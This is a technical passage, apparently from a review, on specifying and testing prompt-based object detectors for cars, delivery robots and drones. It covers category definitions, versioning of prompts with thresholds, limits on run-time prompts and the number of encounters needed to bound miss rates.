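This makes 45 categories based on law and safety and 80 based on appearance. The paper's discussion gives 49 and 100, so the exact totals are unclear. By either count, there are far more categories than the 23 classes labelled in nuScenes (ten in its detection task) or the 66 in Mapillary Vistas, the largest driving dataset in the comparison.

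The lists also differ in content. The datasets added 25 categories to those from the legal text, and most of the ones a car could hit are fixed objects. Some legal categories are places, such as a built-up area, which changes the speed limit but can't be marked with a box. Mori and colleagues conclude that current datasets don't take enough account of law and safety.

For a prompted detector, the category tree helps to separate the reasons for a category from the words used to detect it. No caption describes something as a road user to whom a car must give way, so an engineer needs several prompts based on appearance to cover that one duty. The category tree also shows which mistakes matter. Confusing a tree with a wall doesn't change what the car must do, but most confusions between legal categories lead directly to the car breaking a rule. Mori and colleagues found only two cases in which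 the car could safely assume the stricter category. The direction of a mistake can matter too, since mistaking a child for a dog may be worse than the reverse.

The method has been applied to one country's law and to the duties of a car. It also leaves out relations between objects and anything that can change over time, such as the colour of a traffic light. Whether a car must give way often depends on these, so the categories are only part of what the planner needs.

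### Words, definitions, labelled images and test dummies

Once the categories exist, developers can fix their meaning in several ways. The rider of a mobility scooter is a useful test case.

A single-word prompt is easy to write, and every open-vocabulary detector accepts it. But whether "pedestrian" covers a person riding a scooter depends on the detector's training captions, and two engineers who read the word in a requirement may also disagree about what it covers.

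A written definition can settle the question in one sentence, by including people on mobility scooters and excluding those on bicycles. It can also cover cases that nobody has photographed. It doesn't remove the grounding problem, because it still relies on words such as "mobility scooter", but people usually understand each other well enough to apply it. Detectors make much less use of definitions. In the tests on construction objects by Madaschi and colleagues, definitions were the worst kind of prompt. Madan and colleagues added synonyms from the instructions for nuImages labellers to the prompts of Detic, an older detector, which raised its mAP only from 14.40 to 14.92.

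*SemiVL* (2023), a method for labelling pixels, splits each written definition into separate names and assigns them all to the same class. It also gives the background class a list of names, so that things the definition leaves out can be matched to those names instead. An engineer could similarly map the prompts "mobility scooter" and "wheelchair" to the pedestrian category, and add "bicycle" as a prompt outside that category.

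The names should come from the definition, not from a language model's general knowledge. When the researchers asked GPT-3.5 for kinds of chair, it included "stool", but the dataset they were using counts stools as background. They also found no public labelling guidelines for COCO, so developers who test on it can only infer what each class includes from the class names and labelled examples.

A labelled reference set shows the boundaries of a category through examples. If every scooter rider in it is labelled "pedestrian", a tester can count how many the detector misses. But if none of its images contains a three-wheeled cargo scooter, the set doesn't show how to label that scooter's rider.

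Text and example images seem to work best together. *Thinking Like an Annotator* (2023) compared how well labelling instructions made of text, images, or text-image pairs picked out objects in nuImages. For adult pedestrians, AP was 7.2 with text, 11.8 with images and 12.0 with pairs. For construction workers, text did better than images (30.5 against 21.4), and pairs reached 31.4. Averaged over all classes, pairs beat images alone by 1.88 points. People who label nuImages also get both written descriptions and example images.

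A physical test target avoids the grounding problem by replacing the category with one particular object. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, does this in its rule on automatic emergency braking, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024). Its adult dummy represents a man of average size, and its child dummy a child of six or seven. Both have black hair, a black torso, blue legs that move as if walking, and no facial features. The rule also specifies how they reflect infrared light and radar, using a standard from ISO (2018) that sets requirements for the size, shape and reflection of pedestrian targets. These specifications are meant to let different testers get the same results.

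The current text, eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, is close to a pure performance specification. A car travelling at any speed between 10 and 60 km/h must stop without touching an adult dummy that crosses from the right at 5 km/h. It must do this in daylight and in near darkness, with both low and high beams. In the child test, which is run only in daylight, the dummy steps out from behind two parked vehicles. No test takes place in rain or fog. The car also must not brake hard for a steel plate on the road or a gap between two parked cars.

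These requirements don't apply yet. In a press release of 24 November 2026, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, NHTSA proposed moving the compliance date for large manufacturers from September 2029 to September 2031. Preliminary tests had shown that current systems perform poorly at high speed and in low light.

The standard requires cars to brake for pedestrians in general, but it defines only the test dummy, not "pedestrian". Both dummies have two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, so they match Salay and Czarnecki's description of a standing body almost exactly and share its gaps. Neither dummy is on a mobility scooter or in a wheelchair. NHTSA defines emergency braking as a response to vehicles, objects and road users, but limits these tests to pedestrians until more research supports wider ones.

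A test with a dummy also doesn't reveal which prompt worked. If the vocabulary contains "mannequin" and the car brakes for anything with that name, the car could pass every test although its detector never responded to "pedestrian". If the car doesn't brake for mannequins and the names compete for a score, it might fail because the detector correctly called the dummy a mannequin, even if the detector has no difficulty with real people. Testers therefore need the detector's output as well as the result on the track.

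For a prompted detector, the written definition should come first, because people can use it to decide cases that no image or dummy covers. They can then choose reference images, targets and prompts that fit the definition.

### From hazard to prompt for a delivery robot

Consider a robot that carries groceries along pavements at 1.5 metres a second. The example and all its numbers are invented.

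The robot must not run into people, but it doesn't need a prompt for that. Salay and Czarnecki note that a requirement to detect all obstacles within 10 metres, unlike "detect all pedestrians", can be specified precisely and met with lidar or radar and ordinary programming. This requirement also covers pedestrians. They describe a design called a safety envelope, in which a programmed component like this provides the safety and a learned component only improves behaviour within the limits set by the first. The robot therefore stops for anything in its path.

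Stopping creates a different hazard. On a narrow pavement, a stationary robot can block a wheelchair user, who may have to go down the kerb into traffic to get past. Someone on foot can usually squeeze by. When a wheelchair user approaches, the robot must stop early and reverse to the last place where the pavement is wide enough. It can't determine when to do this from an obstacle map alone, so in this case it needs to know what is approaching.

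The category contains everyone who needs the same reaction, as in Mori and colleagues' method. The engineer defines it as people who need at least 90 centimetres of clear width because of something they ride, push or lean on, such as a wheelchair, mobility scooter, walking frame or pushchair.

**Borderline cases.** A person pushing an empty wheelchair needs the same width, so the definition includes them. The engineer also includes an empty wheelchair parked outside a shop. It doesn't need to get past, but reversing for it takes the robot only a few seconds, and the detector then doesn't have to distinguish empty wheelchairs from occupied ones. The definition excludes someone wheeling a bicycle, because they can lift it past the robot, and it excludes wheelchairs on posters. The engineer records each decision in the written definition, with a few labelled pictures.

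Since empty wheelchairs count, the prompt can be the plain noun "wheelchair". The other candidate prompts are "mobility scooter", "walking frame" and "pushchair". Suppose that in tests the detector finds more pushchairs with "stroller" than with "pushchair", perhaps because the American word is more common in captions. The engineer then approves "stroller" as the prompt, but the definition keeps "pushchair", the word the company's staff use.

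The detector gives walking frames lower scores than wheelchairs, so the engineer sets a threshold of 0.30 for "wheelchair" and 0.15 for "walking frame". The engineer also sets a separate threshold for each of the other two prompts.

**The required range.** The wheelchair user also moves at 1.5 metres a second, so the two approach each other at 3. The robot takes one second to confirm a detection over several frames, which uses up 3 metres. It then brakes at 1 metre per second squared and needs 1.5 seconds to stop. In that time it travels 1.1 metres and the wheelchair travels 2.3. To leave 5 metres between them when the robot starts to reverse, the detector must find the wheelchair at

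$$3 + 1.1 + 2.3 + 5 = 11.4 \text{ metres}$$

The engineer rounds this up to 12.

**The permitted miss rate.** The company expects 10,000 such meetings a year and will allow at most ten to end with someone blocked. It assumes that remote operators, who watch stopped robots, can clear the way in time in nine out of ten missed cases. The detector can therefore miss up to 100 meetings a year, or 1 per cent. It must first find the person at 12 metres, and the distance shrinks by 3 metres while the detection is confirmed, so a miss means that the robot has not confirmed a detection by the time the person is 9 metres away. Recall on single images doesn't measure this miss rate directly, because the detector can repeat a mistake from frame to frame. The company also needs evidence for its assumption about the operators and for the miss rate, which takes a large number of test meetings to confirm.

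| Item | Entry | Where the company records it |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Robot blocks someone, who enters the road | Hazard analysis |
| Reaction | Stop early and reverse to a wide place | Planner requirements, with a list linking prompts to reactions |
| Category | People who need 90 cm because of an aid or vehicle | Concept specification |
| Borderline cases | Empty wheelchair in, bicycle and poster out | Concept specification and reference images |
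| Wordings | "wheelchair", "mobility scooter", "walking frame", "stroller" | The prompts |
| Thresholds | 0.30 for "wheelchair", 0.15 for "walking frame", others set separately | Detector settings |
| Range | 12 metres | Performance specification |
| Miss rate | At most 1 per cent of meetings | Performance specification |

The prompts contain only the wordings. They give the detector an approximate category, but the words "walking frame" don't specify the 90 centimetres, the reversing or the 12 metres. An engineer who inherits the robot with only its list of prompts couldn't reconstruct the rest. They might well replace "stroller" with "pushchair" for consistency, or delete "walking frame" because it produces many false detections.

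### One version number for prompt, model and threshold

The test results for this robot apply to one combination of prompts, model and thresholds. Suppose the supplier releases a new model with a higher mAP, and the company installs it without changing the prompts, the thresholds or the requirement. If the new model gives lower scores to walking frames, many of them will fall below the 0.15 threshold, and the robot will start to block people who use them.

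The company can guard against this by giving the combination a single version number. The record for each version should contain all the prompts, because names can affect each other's scores. It should give their exact text, in order, including plurals and any added phrase such as "a photo of". It should also identify the model file and list the thresholds, the image size, and the reaction linked to each prompt. At startup, the robot's software can compare the installed files with the record and keep the robot from driving if they differ.

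Any edit then creates a new version, which has no test results until someone reruns the tests. The certification process determines whether an outside body must also approve the change.

The written definition needs its own version number. If the company later decides that the robot must also make way for people wheeling bicycles, the prompts and the model may stay the same for a while, but the reference images need new labels. The old miss rate no longer applies, because it left out these people.

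## Prompts written while the system is running

A single version number for the prompts, model and thresholds works only if the prompts stay the same during use. Some developers want prompts to change during use, so their robots accept a sentence from an operator, or a phrase from a language model, and start looking for whatever it names. Each new prompt then creates an untested version of the system.

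### Why let anyone change the prompts

The best argument for writing prompts while the system is running is that hazards depend on the task, and engineers can't list every case in advance. *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation* (Brunke, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a robot arm that can safely carry a dry sponge over a laptop but not a cup of water. Similarly, a cleaning robot may cross a gym mat on most days, but not while someone is exercising on it.

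Detecting obstacles without naming them doesn't solve this problem, because a robot that maps only shapes treats a rug or a floor mat as free space. In *Updating Robot Safety Representations Online from Natural Language Feedback*, Santos, Li and colleagues (2024) simulated a robot in two homes. With only a map of physical obstacles, the robot drove over a rug and an exercise area that its owner wanted it to avoid.

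An operator can fix an omission in the vocabulary while the system is running. If coffee spills on the floor of a warehouse where a robot works and nobody put "coffee spill" in the vocabulary, the operator can add the phrase immediately, whereas retraining a model might take weeks. An untested prompt is probably better than no prompt here, as long as it can't weaken the robot's existing safeguards.

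### From a sentence to a limit on motion

Santos and colleagues also tested their method on a small wheeled robot with a camera that measures colour and depth. The operator's instruction was "Avoid the area surrounded by caution tape". OWLv2 drew a box around the matching part of the image, and the software used the depth measurements to project the box onto the floor. It then added this patch to the failure set, the places the robot must never enter. Until then, the set had contained only mapped obstacles.

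To stay out of the failure set, the robot has to react before it reaches the edge. A method called Hamilton-Jacobi reachability works out how early. Leaving out disturbances such as wheel slip, which the full method also covers, it computes

$$V(s) = \max_{\pi} \min_{t \ge 0} h(s_t)$$

Here $s$ is the robot's current state, $\pi$ is a way of driving from there, and $h$ is the signed distance to the failure set, negative inside it. The minimum gives the closest approach on each path, and the maximum gives the value for the best path. If $V$ is negative, the robot will enter the failure set however it drives.

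Suppose the delivery robot from the earlier example, which needs 1.1 metres to stop, heads straight for the tape and has no room to turn. From 2 metres away, it can stop with 0.9 metres to spare, so $V$ is 0.9. From 0.8 metres away, $V$ is −0.3 and the robot can no longer stop before the tape. A safety filter lets the ordinary planner drive while $V$ is well above zero, and otherwise takes over with the safest available action.

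The real robot stayed out of the taped area and reached its goal in 26.2 seconds, compared with 17.6 seconds when it cut through. Without the filter, a planner that knew about the taped area avoided it but hit a physical obstacle. In one simulated home, the software needed about 3 seconds to recalculate $V$, and an instruction given 12 seconds into the run came too late for the robot to avoid the mat completely.

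### What the guarantee assumes

The controller guarantees that the robot will stay out of the failure set if the model of its motion is right and the calculation finishes in time, but not that the failure set contains the taped area. If OWLv2 misses the tape, the robot can drive straight through the area while $V$ stays positive. Santos and colleagues leave calibrating the detector to future work.

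The wording of the instruction also affects the size of the forbidden region. In the simulated home gym, the region was 0.83 times its true size when the instruction named the "floormat and weights", and 4.04 times when it named the "exercise station", which covered most of the room. The smaller region left at least 17 per cent of the real one unprotected, partly because the software ignores distant pixels. For a rug in a hallway, four wordings all gave a region of about the right size. Rewording a query changes OWLv2's results fairly little, but on Pro-Bench it found fewer than half of the objects however the operator's query was worded.

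*From Words to Safety* (Feng, Zhang and Bansal, 2025) builds on this work. GPT-4o, a language model, turns each instruction into a form with five fields: the type of limit, the object, a distance to keep, a maximum speed and a maximum turning speed. The form can therefore express speed limits as well as places to avoid. For "be extra careful near stairs", the robot complies if it is far enough from the stairs or slow enough.

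They also replaced the detector's boxes with more exact outlines. In simulated tests with zones to avoid, their robot followed the instruction in every trial. A version that used the boxes did so in 70 per cent of trials, and it ran out of time in 45 per cent because the forbidden region was too large. But the simulation assumed perfect depth measurements, and the new controller plans only a short time ahead, so it gives no formal guarantee.

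### Limits that a model writes or learns

In the system that Brunke and colleagues built, a language model works out the limits without an instruction from the operator. The software maps the objects on a table and gives each the closest name from a fixed list of indoor categories. GPT-4o then judges, for each object, which positions are unsafe for whatever the arm is holding. If a cup of water must not pass above a laptop, the software extends the laptop's shape upwards and forbids the whole column. The controller enforces

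$$\dot{h} \ge -\alpha(h)$$

where $h$ is zero at the edge of the forbidden region and positive outside it, and $\dot{h}$ is how fast $h$ changes. The arm must therefore slow down as it gets closer. The language model also decides whether the arm should take extra care near an object, in which case the software uses a smaller $\alpha$. In one demonstration, for which the researchers set the level of caution by hand, $\alpha(h)$ was $h^2$ normally and $h^2/4$ with extra care. At $h = 0.5$, this lowers the permitted rate of approach from 0.25 to 0.0625.

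With the filter on, the arm broke no limits in 40 test runs, but the researchers counted violations against limits that the system itself had generated. The result therefore shows only that the controller enforces the limits it is given. The researchers tested the language model separately on more than 50 constraints with known answers. When they asked about one relationship at a time, it found 99 per cent of the real constraints, but only 60 per cent of the limits it proposed were correct. When they asked for all limits at once, the figures fell to 78 and 29 per cent. They had also adjusted the prompt on this dataset, so results in an unfamiliar kitchen could be worse. If the map labels a laptop as a "tray", the language model may not propose a limit that keeps water away from it.

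Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026), in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, instead trained a single filter that takes the constraint as text, such as "avoid the milk box". In one simulated task, the filter reduced the share of runs with a forbidden collision from 76 to 46 per cent, but the share in which the arm finished its job fell from 100 to 40 per cent. A version given the exact position of every object also had a collision rate of 46 per cent, so better vision alone would probably not prevent the remaining collisions. In a separate test, the collision rate was 26 per cent with familiar objects and 52 per cent with new ones.

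They also tried prompts that named an absent object. When the instruction said "cube" but the object of the named colour was a cylinder, the filter still guided the arm to the right objects in 64 per cent of runs, compared with 72 per cent with the correct word. Using the nearest match is reasonable when the instruction is to avoid something, but the arm may pick up the wrong object if it is told to fetch one.

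A language model that watches for violations would be a useful backup, but current models aren't reliable enough. Tabbara and colleagues asked eleven models whether an image showed a robot breaking a stated constraint. The best, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, recognized 56 per cent of the violations, and two models recognized none.

### Turning a regulation into detector phrases

The text can come from a written regulation instead of an operator. *Visual Compliance via Executable Safety Rule Entailment* (Kim, Kwack and colleagues, September 2026) presented GUARDEN, a system that checks images against rules such as those in New York City's building code. One rule prohibits anything that reduces the required width of an escape route.

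Before GUARDEN sees any images, a language model breaks the rule into atomic propositions, simple statements that are either true or false of an image. Each one describes the state of an object or the relation between two objects. A second model scores the result and sends it back for improvement. For the escape route, the core of the rule becomes

$$\exists x:\ \mathrm{obstruction}(x) \wedge \mathrm{inside}(x, \mathrm{corridor}) \wedge \neg\,\mathrm{permitted}(x)$$

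If some object $x$ makes all three parts true, the image shows a violation.

A detector cannot determine what counts as an "obstruction" in a particular corridor, so GUARDEN uses a vision-language model to write the prompts. For each new image, the model uses the rule and the image to generate phrases for the detector, SAM 3. In one example, the model named a window air conditioner. SAM 3 located it, and fixed geometric rules established that its bounding box lay entirely inside the corridor's. The air conditioner was not a permitted projection, so GUARDEN reported a violation.

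If SAM 3's confidence is below 0.8, the vision-language model generates other phrases until one reaches that threshold and the model confirms the match. GUARDEN stores the successful phrase and reuses it for later images.

The table compares the F1 scores of the same vision-language model judging the image directly, the best of five other methods, and GUARDEN. The last column gives GUARDEN's estimated time per image.

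| Rules | Direct judgement | Best other method | GUARDEN | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food safety | 45.4 | 82.6 | 84.4 | 11.6 |
| Construction safety | 78.6 | 84.2 | 86.4 | 10.7 |
| Social media content | 26.6 | 59.5 | 69.0 | 8.6 |
| Advertising | 57.1 | 57.4 | 74.9 | 10.4 |

GUARDEN came first in all four areas, but its lead was only about two points in food and construction safety, the two areas closest to a robot's work. The images were AI-generated, mostly from written records of real violations, so photographs of a real building site may be harder for it. The system takes around ten seconds per image, so it could help a robot inspect a site but is too slow to steer the robot.

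The choice of phrase matters a great deal, since the construction score fell from 86.4 to 75.5 without the substitute phrases. GUARDEN needs them less often as its store grows, but this improvement levels off. After GUARDEN had checked 500 to 600 propositions, SAM 3's first attempt still failed for about 10 per cent of visible targets in construction images and 20 per cent in food images.

In the corridor example, Kim and colleagues note that the verdict depends entirely on the model choosing the air conditioner as the obstruction. If it had written only "cardboard box", SAM 3 would have found nothing, and the blocked escape route would have passed the inspection even though the logic worked correctly.

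A missed object can also cause GUARDEN to report a violation that isn't there. For example, the building code requires "no smoking" signs on construction sites, and the detector may miss one that is present. If the sign is missing and a substitute phrase causes the detector to accept a different one, an unsafe site passes, and the mistake can recur on the next image because the phrase is stored. An engineer therefore can't make the whole system more cautious by lowering one detection threshold.

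The first step, breaking down a rule, can also go wrong. In the advertising rules, 86 per cent of these errors came from vague words such as "large". Because the broken-down rule is readable, people can find and repair such errors. In one case, restoring a missing condition raised the rule's F1 score from 1.3 to 100.

### Choosing where a drone lands

Bong, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamic Open Vocabulary Enhanced Safe-landing with Intelligence (DOVESEI)*, used text prompts to find emergency landing sites for a drone. A segmentation model marks the parts of the camera image that match words for suitable ground, and the drone heads for a large, compact patch near the centre of its view. In simulated flights over satellite images of Paris, the drone started at 100 metres and had to descend to 20 metres above a suitable place. It succeeded in 29 of 50 flights with a mask that hides ground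 far from the chosen spot, but in only 3 without the mask, because the marked areas changed too much from frame to frame.

The team had chosen the prompts by hand and used the same ones everywhere. Its next paper, *PEACE* (2023), calls this a significant limitation and argues that prompts should adapt to each image. *BlabberSeg* (2024) made segmentation faster, partly by reusing stored prompt vectors, which saves time only while the prompts stay the same.

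In *Ask to Land* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2026), the user names the landing platform, such as "black chair". YOLO-World finds it, a second model outlines it, and a learned controller steers a real drone onto it, even if it moves. The controller receives only a small black-and-white mask of the target, not the text, so it can't detect when YOLO-World has picked the wrong object and will try to land on that object. The system also doesn't check whether the named object is safe to land on.

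When a prompt names something to avoid, the dangerous error is a miss. When it names a place to land, a false detection is more dangerous because it can bring the drone down on a crowd or a road, while a miss only delays the landing. Sun and colleagues lowered the confidence threshold so that the drone would not lose its target. A low threshold helps with tracking a platform that someone has already checked, but the threshold should be high for choosing an emergency landing site.

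### Comparing the road with hazard phrases

In driving, a model can compare the whole camera image with phrases that describe danger. Greer, Keskar and colleagues (2026), in *Vision and Language*, did this with CLIP on about 200 videos of unexpected hazards and on ordinary driving footage. Their system raised an alert when the image's similarity to a hazard phrase exceeded its similarity to a phrase for normal driving by more than a threshold.

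The researchers used seven categories of hazard, such as animals and road debris, plus a general "hazard" prompt. When any one of these could trigger an alert, the system caught 99 per cent of the hazard videos but also gave a false alert in 66 per cent of the normal ones. When an alert required both the general prompt and at least one category to trigger, the system caught 92 per cent and gave a false alert in 30 per cent of the normal videos. The researchers chose the thresholds using the same videos, so results on new footage would probably be worse.

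Even that false-alert rate is too high for automatic braking, though the signal might make a car slow down slightly or save a clip for review. The wording also mattered. For construction zones, the pair "road work ahead" and "a road with nothing unusual" scored 0.564 on a scale where 1 means the alerts were perfectly timed. The pair "construction zone" and "a clear lane with no hazard" scored 0.305. An operator who typed the second pair would have no reason to suspect that it was so much worse.

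A vision-language model could instead name the unusual hazard and pass the name to a detector, as GUARDEN does with obstructions. The detector would then locate the hazard, which CLIP's score for the whole image does not do. But many hazards in these videos cover less than 50 by 50 pixels when the driver starts to react, so the model might not recognize them in time to help.

Greer and colleagues also gave passengers' instructions to a model that plans a car's path. The instructions removed some extreme planning failures, but with the worst 2.5 per cent of scenes left out, the average error was slightly higher with an instruction (2.93) than without one (2.88). The test was also easier than real use, because annotators wrote each instruction after watching what the driver did, so the text hinted at the correct path.

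### Limits on run-time prompts

No published study appears to compare ways of controlling prompts written during use. Three options are a list of approved phrases, confirmation by the operator, and a rule that new prompts may add restrictions but never remove them. The table shows how each would handle four cases.

| Case | Approved list | Operator confirms the region | Additions only |
|---|---|---|---|
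| "Avoid the exercise station" marks most of the room | Testing may have ruled out the phrase | Operator sees the problem and rewords | Robot avoids most of the room |
| "Avoid the caution tape", but the detector misses the tape | Less likely with a tested phrase | Operator sees that nothing is marked | No protection from the tape |
| "Ignore the mannequins" | Rejected unless approved | Operator may approve it by mistake | Rejected |
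| A new kind of spill | Unavailable until tested | Available at once | Available at once |

Allowing only prompts from an approved list provides the best evidence for each prompt, but leaves no way to respond to something nobody expected. Approving phrases one at a time is also not enough for a detector such as Grounding DINO, because one name in a prompt can change the scores of others. Feng and colleagues compromise by restricting the kind of limit an instruction can set while leaving the choice of object open.

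Their system also asks the user when an instruction is unclear. In 60 attempts, GPT-4o filled in the form correctly 52 times and asked for clarification the other 8 times. Asking for clarification checks the words but not what the detector does with them, so showing the operator the marked region on the camera image would be better. Even then, the operator can confirm only what is currently in view. The method suits a slow robot with someone watching it, but there is no time for it in a fast-moving car.

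Santos and colleagues' robot only adds regions to its failure set, so a badly worded prompt can't remove a wall or an earlier restriction. But false detections and spills that have since been mopped up also stay on the map, and the robot may eventually have nowhere left to go. A stationary robot can be a hazard too, as when the delivery robot blocks a wheelchair user. The operator therefore needs a way to delete regions added during use, but should not be able to delete the restrictions that engineers tested.

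The rule has to apply to the limits on motion as well as to the list of prompts. Adding "mannequin" to a shared prompt can lower a real pedestrian's score for "pedestrian" enough that the detector misses them. The software can prevent this by running each new prompt separately, as SAM 3 always does, and leaving the tested vocabulary unchanged.

"Additions only" also fails for prompts that define what is allowed. Adding "flat roof" to a drone's landing prompts gives it more places to land, and adding an exception to a building rule lets more sites pass. An approved list is safer for these prompts. Whichever limits the developer chooses, the software should log every run-time prompt with the image and the region it produced, so that investigators can establish after an accident what the machine had been told to detect.

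## Testing a prompted detector

Before a machine goes into service, its developer needs test results for one complete version of the detector, with its model, prompts, thresholds and image settings.

### A test for the delivery robot

The delivery robot described earlier has to make way for people who need 90 centimetres of clear pavement. Its prompts are "wheelchair", "mobility scooter", "walking frame" and "stroller", and it must confirm a detection before the person is within 9 metres. As before, the robot's numbers are invented.

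The company records meetings between its robots and people on pavements, then runs the detector on the recordings with the working thresholds, such as 0.30 for "wheelchair". It uses all four prompts on every frame, as OV3D-Bench does with its longer lists, because there is no way to tell in advance which names will apply as the robot moves. The evaluator checks whether the software confirmed each person in time. If the detector labels a wheelchair a "mobility scooter", the robot still reacts correctly, so the meeting counts as a success. The evaluator records the wrong name anyway, in case someone later programs the robot to react differently to the two names.

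| Part of the test | Recordings | Result to report |
|---|---|---|
| People the definition includes | Meetings with each kind of aid | Share not confirmed by 9 metres |
| Absent queries | Pavements with none of the aids, some with shopping trolleys or parked bicycles | False reversals per hour |
| Borderline cases | Empty wheelchairs, people wheeling bicycles, wheelchairs on posters | Share handled as the written definition requires |
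| Approved wordings | All of the above, once for each approved vocabulary | The same three results, plus people found with one wording and missed with another |

Queries for aids that are not in the image matter because most pavements contain none for most of the day, and every false detection makes the robot reverse unnecessarily.

The test in the last row can take many runs. If the company approves two wordings for each of the four names, it has 16 possible vocabularies. With Grounding DINO, it must test all 16, because the wording of one name can change the scores of the others. OWLv2 scores each name separately, so eight runs are enough, one for each wording. The company can summarize the differences with two measures, the gap between wordings (from LexiDet-OVD) and prompt-consistent recall (from Pro-Bench).

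The company should choose the wordings and thresholds on other recordings. Generated images may be good enough for choosing the wording. Lundqvist, Ranario and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your VFM Speak Plant?*, searched for the best prompts for detecting cowpea flowers. On real photographs, the YOLO-World prompt they chose using simulated plants had a mAP of 0.374, and the one they chose using labelled photographs had 0.353.

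The test recordings must stay unused until everything else is final. If an engineer lowers a threshold because of a miss in the test, the same recordings can't show that the new version passes, because the engineer has fitted the threshold to them.

### Why average precision is not enough

AP summarises performance across all confidence thresholds, but a robot uses only one threshold for each prompt. Carion and colleagues note that AP ignores calibration, which can make models "difficult to use in practice", so they score SAM 3 only on predictions with a confidence above 0.5. For models without a built-in threshold, researchers have to choose one. Liang and colleagues tested thresholds from 0.05 to 0.95 on LVIS, in steps of 0.05, and kept the one that gave each model its best combined score. This threshold was 0.2 for OWLv2 and 0.15 for YOLO-World. These values balance misses against false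 detections on everyday photographs, so a company that copied them would not be considering its own hazards.

A measure based on ranking can also stay almost the same while a system gets worse. Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, studied lidar detectors that discard detections whose uncertainty is above a threshold. They measured how well uncertainty separated correct detections from wrong ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score was 0.844 in clear weather and 0.856 in rain. But with the threshold chosen in clear weather, the average share of accepted detections that were wrong rose from 9 per cent to 17 per cent in rain. AP would probably have fallen somewhat, since extra false detections lower it, but it wouldn't have given the error rate at that threshold.

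Choosing a prompt by AP can also lead to a poor specification. On photographs of cowpea flowers, Lundqvist and colleagues raised OWLv2's mAP from almost zero to 0.35 by changing the prompt from "a flower" to "a closed bud". They advise against using "a closed bud" in practice because it would also pick out undeveloped flowers and small green parts of the plant.

AP also doesn't show how much data it was computed from. A detector can have an AP of 0.9 on fifty recordings or on fifty thousand, but only the larger set can support a claim that misses are very rare.

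### How many encounters a claim needs

Suppose a detector misses a share $p$ of encounters, and the encounters are independent of each other. The chance of no misses in $n$ encounters is $(1-p)^n$. After a test without misses, the developer can rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, any miss rate that would have made this result less than 5 per cent likely. The upper bound on the miss rate is therefore the solution of

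$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad \text{which gives} \quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With no misses in 300 encounters, the bound is 1 per cent. To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, the developer needs about 30,000 encounters, and any miss raises the number:

| Miss rate to rule out | Encounters with no misses | With one miss | With two misses |
|---|---|---|---|
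| 1 in 100 | 300 | 470 | 630 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 | 6,300 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 | 63,000 |

The delivery company allows a miss rate of 1 per cent, so 300 meetings without a miss would be enough. But a detector that misses only 0.5 per cent would pass that test just 22 per cent of the time. If the company plans for 630 meetings and allows up to two misses, the same detector would pass 39 per cent of the time. A company that wants a good detector to pass reliably has to record far more meetings than the minimum. For a limit of 1 in 10,000, even the minimum would take three years of this company's meetings.

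The company also needs enough meetings with each kind of aid. If one in 200 of these meetings involves a walking frame, a robot that finds everyone except people with walking frames has a miss rate of only 0.5 per cent. It meets the overall limit but blocks everyone who uses a walking frame. Testing the four kinds separately takes at least 1,200 meetings in total.

The formula assumes independent encounters, but video frames are not independent. Consecutive labelled frames in nuScenes are half a second apart and show the same objects from nearly the same position. Patel and Jung therefore argue that a whole recording should count as one unit unless a developer can show that its frames are independent. The 150 recordings in the nuScenes validation set are too few to show even that an error rate is below 1 per cent. Patel and Jung's test was conclusive in 168 of 240 cases when they treated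 frames as independent, but in only 5 when they counted recordings. Similarly, thirty encounters with the same wheelchair user outside the same shop provide much less evidence than thirty encounters with different wheelchair users in different places.

They measured error as the share of accepted detections that were wrong. A system can lower that share by rejecting nearly everything. With frames as the unit of counting, any threshold that was chosen in one condition and still met the 1 per cent limit in another rejected at least 71 per cent of the correct detections. They conclude that a safety argument needs a separate limit on missed objects.

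### Why more wordings don't add encounters

If the company tests ten wordings of the prompt on 3,000 recorded encounters, it gets 30,000 results, but from only 3,000 encounters. With no misses, the bound on each wording's miss rate is still 0.1 per cent. If none of the encounters includes a child's walking frame, the company hasn't tested any wording on one. If a parked van hides someone from the camera, all ten wordings will probably miss that person. Similarly, 2,000 generated images made by editing one street scene don't count as 2,000 encounters.

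The company should still test every approved wording, because a miss rate measured with one doesn't carry over to another. Testing more wordings also makes it more likely that one will pass by luck. Patel and Jung point out that a safety argument that relies on several results must divide the permitted error between them. To be 95 per cent confident that all ten wordings meet the limit, the company can allow each only a 0.5 per cent chance of passing wrongly. The bound then becomes about 5.3/n, so demonstrating a limit of 1 in 10,000 takes about 53,000 encounters. The same recordings can be used for every wording, but the detector has to process each recording ten times.

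An unrestricted prompt can be worded in a practically endless number of ways. Lundqvist and colleagues divided prompts for cowpea flowers into eight parts, including colour, size and grammar, with four to eight options for each. Combining every option would give more than a million prompts for one kind of flower. They tried about 40 prompts per detector, then combined the most promising parts. One part was an emoji, which few safety engineers would think to test. Adding a bouquet emoji to the best text prompt raised YOLO-World's mAP on simulated images from 0.433 to 0.498.

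Operators can also name new kinds of object, which is a bigger problem because each name must be tested on its own encounters. Recordings of wheelchairs can't be used to measure how often the detector misses a "coffee spill". Testing twenty new names against a miss-rate limit of 1 in 10,000 would take 600,000 encounters.

Nobody can list everything operators will type, so a developer can at most test a sample of prompts and estimate the average miss rate. Munim and colleagues prove a guarantee on this average for models that label pixels, provided that the tested names are a random sample of those people may request. When they instead used the standard benchmark classes, which tend to be common things, the miss rate for added names was 17.6 to 22.3 per cent, against a target of 10. Even when the guarantee holds, it covers only the average, so the detector may still miss a particular object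 every time.

### Two tests of language models on traffic images

Two studies from 2026 tested whether multimodal language models can recognize objects in traffic. Both gave the models a fixed list of categories, much like a vocabulary.

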